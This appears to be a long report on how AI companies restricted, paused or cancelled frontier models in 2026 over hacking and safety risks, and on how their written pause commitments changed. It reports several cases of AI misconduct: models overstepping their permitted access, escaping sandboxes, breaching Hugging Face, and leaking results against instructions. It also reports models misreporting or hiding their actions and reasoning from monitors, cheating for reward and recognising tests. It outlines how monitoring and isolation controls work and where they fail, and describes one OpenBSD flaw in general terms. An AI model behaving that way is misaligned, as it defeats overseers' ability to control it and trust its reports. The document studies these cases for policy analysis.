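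The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could report a start so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, like a mileage counter passing its highest number. OpenBSD would then treat the start as both below the gap and above everything already acknowledged. It would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD turned up several dozen other findings and cost Anthropic less than $20,000, which a small criminal gang could afford.

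Turning a flaw into an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, and Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine that its developers had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test covered only the engine, without the browser's other defences, but in a separate case Mythos Preview chained four flaws together to break out of a browser completely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

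Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret and published digital fingerprints of some of its findings, which it could later use to prove that it had them in April. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and OODA Loop reported the results. In controlled tests, the institute gave the model access to vulnerable networks and told it to attack them. The model carried out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

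### Who got the model, and for what

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as a primary reason for not releasing it generally. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did (programs that find bugs by feeding software random input). But patching takes time, and attackers could have the advantage until defenders catch up. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available.

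Neither the law nor Anthropic's written safety policy required this. The company was discussing the model's abilities with US officials, so it did not decide in isolation, but the choice was still one of the most voluntary among the cases so far.

Anthropic selected organisations whose software many people depend on. It named eleven partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and maintainers of open-source software could apply. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice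 break-ins.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Project Glasswing was therefore also a paid product sold to a few customers, and Anthropic gave up only part of the model's possible revenue.

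### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic wanted to release models of the same class as Mythos Preview once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not plan to sell Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It planned to try the new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic released a model of this class to the public nine weeks after the April announcement. OpenAI and Google later restricted models for shorter periods.

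| Model | Limited release in 2026 | First users | Wider release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | A limited version of its successor, Fable 5, on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June | Partners with US government approval | July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Cybersecurity defenders vetted by Google | 13 October |
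| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Cybersecurity defenders selected by Google | 10 November |

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to disable it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes the suspension as brief.

Nine weeks is a short time for repairing software. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, which gives some idea of how long repairs can take. Many of the flaws found in April may therefore still have been unfixed when Fable came out, so much of the protection had to come from the safeguards on the public version.

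In October Anthropic replaced its single group of partners with a three-tier access programme. Security professionals who qualify can use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with weaker versions of the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved to a tier called Specialized Access. This lets Anthropic sell one model widely while limiting what most customers can do with it, provided the classifiers work and Anthropic vets people well.

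### GPT-5.6 and the word "voluntary"

The US government helped decide who could use GPT-5.6 first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in late June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The government's request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The cyber office's involvement suggests officials were worried about hacking, as Anthropic had been about Mythos Preview.

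A company that voluntarily restricts a model normally sets the terms itself. Anthropic decided who joined Project Glasswing, what they could do with the model and what would have to happen before a wider release. OpenAI's only large decision was whether to accept a restriction it could lawfully have refused. Under that restriction, officials had to approve each customer, and the limits ended when the administration lifted them.

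OpenAI had its own reasons for caution and may well have staggered the release anyway, which is one argument for the word. But it objected to the arrangement, so it probably would not have chosen these terms.

By the autumn, the government had turned such requests into a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Google was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. A standing process is fairer than a sudden request because companies can plan for it and rivals face the same expectation. It also makes it harder to tell whether a company is taking part willingly, since it may be acting out of caution or to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. The best evidence that the process is voluntary would be a company openly declining it and then selling its model without a penalty.

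### Two restrictions of thirteen days

Google had already held back a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, because a tool for finding flaws could also help attackers. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported Google's figures for a test on the JavaScript engine V8, in which the model found 55 confirmed problems, compared with 47 for the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. The standard model therefore seems to have offered most of the same ability, at least on this test.

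Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the first time that year that it had restricted its main model. The announcement came a day after Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei signed a voluntary accord on AI risks at the White House, and in the same month that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Google wanted to keep hackers from misusing the model and to gather feedback from testers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google said only that public access would come "soon" (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

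The first users of Argon came from Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. The program gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the vetted group could use it without guardrails.

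On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Fifteen days later it introduced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again limited it to selected defenders. Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and improving the guardrails, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google also put Carbon through the government's voluntary testing, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

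Google released Carbon more widely on 10 November, again to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Google did not say when cheaper plans would include it. The Ultra requirement probably had little to do with concerns about hacking, because Google was now selling the model to people it had not vetted as defenders.

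Both restrictions lasted exactly 13 days, which is enough time to collect reports from testers and adjust a filter, but far too little for defenders to find and repair most of the flaws in a large system. A month into Anthropic's own search, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Google's claim that it was improving its guardrails is therefore more convincing than Fairwind's promise of a "critical head start". The match may be a coincidence, but it also fits a release schedule that Google planned before the testers reported anything.

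The restriction on Carbon also came when rivals had models of similar general ability. Carbon scored 59 on an index of overall performance by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Argon. The index does not specifically measure hacking, so Carbon may still have been more dangerous than its score suggests. But by Commey's reasoning, the restriction probably protected fewer people than the one in April, because more attackers could now turn to another model.

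### Caution, publicity, capacity or favoured customers

Caution is the best supported of Anthropic's possible motives. Developers have patched the flaws Anthropic described in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, and the British tests support its account of the model's abilities. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* collected similar testimony from people outside the company. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish into something he had to take seriously. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

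This testimony can also count against Anthropic. Both men were describing AI-written reports in general, many of which must have come from models already on sale. Simon Willison, a developer and commentator, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Holding back Mythos Preview may have denied attackers a large improvement, especially in writing exploits, but they could already get some help from other models.

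The suspicion that Anthropic withheld the model for publicity dates from the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had never published a model card, a detailed description of a model's abilities and risks, without offering the model commercially. The 244-page card publicized a model that most readers could not buy, but it also gave outsiders information they needed to judge the decision. Willison called the claim that a model is too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz", but wrote, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

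Google's announcements are more open to the charge. It published results in which Carbon came first in 15 of 17 comparisons, and news of the model's top ranking spread while almost nobody could use it. Franzen found that Google had not yet given developers a technical specification or a public way to connect to Carbon. A restricted release lets a company advertise a model before the product is ready, and outsiders can't easily tell two weeks of caution from the last two weeks of ordinary preparation. Google said it restricted access because it needed feedback and better guardrails, and that may still be true.

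Scarce computing capacity is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mythos Preview's prices were 12.5 times the introductory rates Google later set for Argon, which fits a model that was expensive to run. OpenAI's waiting list for DALL-E 2 in 2022 showed that a company can be short of capacity and worried about misuse at the same time. But Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, which a company very short of capacity would be reluctant to do. It also limited its partners to defensive work, whereas a company that only needed to ration computing power could have sold access to the highest bidders for any use. In its announcement, Anthropic gave security as the reason and did not mention capacity.

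The limits Google kept after 10 November look more like rationing. Subscribers could use Carbon in Search only up to a daily limit, and both of its developer prices were due to double on 1 December. Google still recommended Argon, which uses fewer tokens, for most coding and office work.

The last motive is to give favoured customers an advantage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the Glasswing partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Fairwind's members include Google's own cloud customers. A company that gets such a model first can repair its products before its competitors can repair theirs. Small software companies and hospitals outside the chosen group had to wait, even though they might have been easier to attack.

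The choice of partners can also be defended on security grounds. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation maintain the operating systems that most people use, and a patch to Linux protects the hospitals that run it. Anthropic gave access to Google, one of its main competitors, which makes a commercial motive less likely. It suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large projects of this kind. Until then, the companies that sell the models decide who gets early protection, and even a decision made for good reasons can favour their largest customers.

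Caution therefore explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview better than the other motives do, although the company benefited from the attention. Google's motive is less clear, because it gave up only 13 days of general sales for each model, little enough that caution, marketing or ordinary preparation could each explain the delay.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that even a slow, careful release of their most powerful models would be safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such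 model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

The fear behind Project Glasswing was that a person might tell Mythos Preview to attack something, so Anthropic kept the model from the public. Mills's sources, who were employees, also worried about models that act against their makers' wishes. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by evading safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. The sources said that the most advanced internal models now sometimes show no reasoning or give a misleading version of it. Vetting customers does not address this problem, because an honest customer may also be unable to control the model.

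One option under debate is to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. This would keep the models from criminals, and the company could watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. The public might still benefit through products and scientific results that the models helped produce. Others at the companies want to go further and stop training new models. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

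Internal use has serious drawbacks as a form of restraint. The company still benefits from the model, including any help in building the next one, so it gives up less than "withholding" suggests. Outsiders cannot test the model and find faults that the staff have missed. And if only two or three companies can use the most capable AI, they gain a large advantage over everyone else, whatever their reason for keeping it.

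Anthropic's spokesperson raised a more basic objection, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Two earlier incidents, neither involving a customer, support this. According to The Decoder, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment during internal use, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Mills reported that unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The spokesperson said that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

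## OpenAI in 2026: paused training and a cancelled model

Several times in 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its model training and testing because it judged the work too risky to continue without better safeguards. It resumed most of the work within weeks. In late September it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

| When (2026) | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
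|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Work on the model's safeguards | Limited access returned |
| July | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Research without those tools | OpenAI cleared jobs one by one |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Work on Astra that met them | Jobs resumed as they met the rules |
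| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Sales and product launches | Training resumed and now runs without live internet access |

### Staff lose access to a long-running model

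In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. During this use, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

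In one case the model was working on a public programming benchmark, and OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark's own instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead, although OpenAI had tried to block outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the entry but could not undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have been harmless.

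OpenAI cut off access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole tasks as well as single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is only modest evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. Staff regained limited access several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July.

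The pause probably did OpenAI little harm, because it was not selling the model. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to discover the rest through limited use. Microsoft's Peter Lee had argued much the same after Tay in 2016, though OpenAI made its discovery while its own staff, not the public, were using the model.

### Hugging Face and the August slowdown

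The break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July, was much more serious. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it in general terms. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on its models, with safeguards reduced so that researchers could measure the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

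OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on 6 August, when it concluded after several days of tests that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, the policy in which OpenAI defines its capability thresholds. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*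 (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August OpenAI mentioned both developments when it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run because it first wanted to use smaller runs to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended. Many jobs involving Astra had also yet to move to more secure systems.

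Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent. That may be true of the August measures, which were also a response to Astra, but the July restrictions plainly followed from the break-in.

Fortune also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model became Critical. OpenAI kept this commitment before it was sure that it applied, and confirmed Astra's rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It deserves credit for acting on a suspicion when it could have used those weeks of uncertainty as an excuse to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking fears. A White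 House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The company was nevertheless under political pressure. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Representative Ted Lieu's website, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed security incidents involving their models, and members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI called its slowdown "pacing model development", a phrase that recalls the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. A company under such pressure benefits from being seen to slow down, but the pressure does not explain the timing of the Astra test results.

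Despite the slowdown, OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's equivalent of a model card, is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay. In practice, reaching the Critical threshold required OpenAI to add protections, and it could sell the model once it believed it had done so.

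### The cost of watching the models

In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored (running a model to produce output). The figure varies a good deal between jobs and does not cover all of the company's computing. Unlike a pause, which ends, monitoring keeps using computing power, and a rival that monitors less can use that power to improve its models.

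OpenAI spent more partly because its earlier monitoring had gaps. Before August it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, its smaller everyday model. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so a misbehaving model could run for an hour.

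OpenAI's biggest potential loss was its largest planned training run, which it put on hold. The company does not appear to have said publicly what became of the run. It may have carried it out later under the new rules, split it into smaller parts or dropped it. OpenAI released a stronger model in November, so frontier training had clearly continued in some form, but it is unclear whether that model came from the delayed run. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it lost a few weeks or the whole project.

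### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026).

The public first heard about the pause on 25 September, alongside separate news about OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had just disclosed that the agents had behaved unexpectedly during the summer while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for AP that in one case agents had found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agents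 had disclosed non-public information.

Condon wrote that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after this disclosure. Constantin later wrote that the pause began five days earlier, right after the model reached the internet. That incident is therefore the more likely trigger, while the disclosure may explain why OpenAI announced the pause when it did. Pauses are hard to date from the outside because a company can stop work for days before telling anyone.

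OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and expected to have to pause again. This condition was much looser than a capability threshold, because OpenAI named no test for the safeguards to pass and gave no outside body a say. President Trump opposed a general slowdown, telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so the White House was hardly forcing the company to stop. But lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slower pace.

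On 28 September OpenAI published a more demanding proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as a goal it was working towards and was still drafting the framework that would codify the practice. The guidelines were not yet a settled rule when it resumed training three days later.

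The pause led OpenAI to replace live internet access with a saved copy of the web in all training of its most advanced models. It announced the change in October and said it would last until better safeguards were ready. It could not isolate the systems completely, because some tests still needed outside connections. OpenAI had its own strongest models attack the new setup to find weaknesses. Constantin reports that they found real flaws, some of them in open-source software that other companies also use, and that OpenAI sent fixes to those projects. OpenAI found no easy way for a model to get out without its monitors noticing, but it expected future models to discover flaws it did not yet know about.

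In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This looks like a large improvement on August's response times, but the 35 seconds don't include the time a monitor takes to notice the problem or the time somebody takes to give the order.

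Customers would hardly have noticed the September pause, because a training pause delays future products and an 11-day delay is easy to hide or make up for. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week after the pause began (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It also held its developer conference on 29 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day, while OpenAI's training was still stopped, so at least one major rival was not waiting for it.

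### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the same day it published its guidelines on safety cases. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Gangwar, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance.

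Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, as Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. Gangwar also reports that the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

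The two faults are worse together than either would be alone. A user who is told that an assistant exceeded its instructions can undo the damage and set a firmer limit, but may not know anything needs correcting if the assistant hides what it did. People who hand a model a long task are also less likely to check each step, so the faults were a particular problem in a model whose main improvement was supposed to be working alone.

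Companies had withheld GPT-2, the voice-cloning models and Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse them, but OpenAI was worried about how GPT-6.1 Astra itself behaved when given a task, which vetting customers would not have fixed.

OpenAI clearly wanted to release the model, and it acted before customers could find the faults, unlike Google, whose users found the problems with Gemini's pictures of people. These are good reasons to count the cancellation as restraint, but it was also ordinary quality control. Businesses do not want software that uses their applications without permission and misreports the result, and a serious accident could have cost OpenAI more than a few weeks of sales. The company may also have been under extra pressure to be careful, because its training was paused and its agents' visits to government websites had been in the news for three days, but the test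 results alone gave it enough reason to cancel.

The cancellation was also narrow. OpenAI kept using the base model beneath GPT-6.1 Astra, the version produced by pretraining, before later training shapes its behavior. Pretraining a frontier model is very expensive, so OpenAI kept a valuable part of its investment. If the dishonesty came from the later training, the company could also try to remove it without pretraining a new model. OpenAI also released other models of the same generation to customers. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, published on 26 October, and links to the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol.

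### What had improved in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertised better professional documents, coding and computer use, and greater efficiency at lower cost.

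*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for the new models. OpenAI reported that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. This is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

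GPT-6.2 Astra may nevertheless have been much more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The overview that Mowshowitz discusses compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI had fixed. Failing to mention an obstacle may also be a smaller fault than misreporting an action. The overview does support the conclusion that the new model was broadly back to the standard of GPT-6 Astra, with one exception.

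Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, thought that standard was too low, because GPT-6 Astra had already seemed "pretty misaligned" to him. He also argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and models harder to control. The system card partly supports him. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. In some tests, the newer model was also better at keeping unwanted behaviour out of the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. Mowshowitz acknowledged that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they could see both the reasoning and the actions.

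OpenAI was at least open about most of this. Mowshowitz praised it for stating plainly that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, its measure of how far a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI also rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and described their safeguards as its strongest so far. A Critical rating had helped to slow training in August, but by November a model with that rating could have an ordinary commercial launch.

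Outside testers had some influence on the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received the model on 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that normally surround the model, an early version rarely refused requests for help with avoiding biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the update added a second layer of protection to one that already worked.

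The day before the launch, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four more outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company, with arrangements for publishing their findings. The programme began too late to settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra was ready, but it could make future claims of improvement easier to check. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. A formal review would make it harder to dismiss test results like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI still decides what counts as passing.

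### Anthropic continues training

Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That could have been a reasonable answer, because a pause mainly gives a company time to add protections it lacks. OpenAI had just admitted that its monitoring did not cover some of its riskier work. A company that already had complete monitoring and strong isolation would have gained much less by pausing.

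This answer is weaker because Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and it too had recently disclosed security incidents. Constantin reports that on 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had made a similar change to its training after an 11-day stop. Anthropic's change suggests that it had come to see its earlier arrangements as insufficient, at least for testing. It does not prove that Anthropic should have paused in August, since the company may have learned something new in the meantime.

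Anthropic showed similar restraint to OpenAI when it delayed one pretraining run for security work, which its spokesperson disclosed in November, but it did so before the run started rather than partway through. If security work takes three weeks, a company loses roughly the same time either way. Doing the work first is usually better, because the model does not become more capable while the protections are still missing. However, outsiders are less likely to notice, since a late start looks like any other change of schedule.

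## Written promises to pause, and how they changed

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, acting on a promise it first put in writing in 2023. Anthropic also made a similar promise in 2023, but dropped the general duty to pause six months before OpenAI's slowdown. Companies make these promises before they know what they will have to give up to keep them, so later revisions are evidence of how much restraint they are still willing to accept.

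| Promise to stop | What had become of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026, except for a duty to delay in two situations |
| Anthropic, 2023: write tests for the next danger level before training models at the level below | Dropped in March 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays critical despite safeguards | Revised in 2025, applied to some work on Astra in August 2026, then under revision again |
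| Google DeepMind, 2024: put work on hold if safeguards are not ready, or add further checks | Weakened in February 2025 to a step the company may take |
| Sixteen companies in Seoul, 2024: do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Never withdrawn, but each company sets its own thresholds |
| Meta, 2025: stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Limited from the start by the word "uniquely" |

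### How a conditional promise works

A conditional promise has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards required at that level, and a commitment to stop if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic (2023) spelled out all four in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk from people using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy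 itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger threshold. If a model crossed the warning line just after one test, its effective compute could grow only fourfold before the next, so it should still be below the threshold when Anthropic noticed.

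Level 3 required security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic also could not release the model until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If a test showed warning signs before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. It could then either show that the test had been too cautious and write a better one, or wait until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

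Anthropic judged each of these steps itself, and nobody outside the company could declare that a model had reached a threshold or order a stop. A pause would therefore depend on a finding by the people who stood to lose most from it, although Anthropic did promise to manage its finances so that it could afford one. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board each quarter on whether the company was keeping its commitments. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors.

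### Anthropic drops its general duty to pause

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In a footnote, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

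Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it kept the basic commitment but added that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define each new level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in clear groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May, still committed the company not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

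The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company switched on its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, although it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold that required them. That month it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft, so they added little to the risk.

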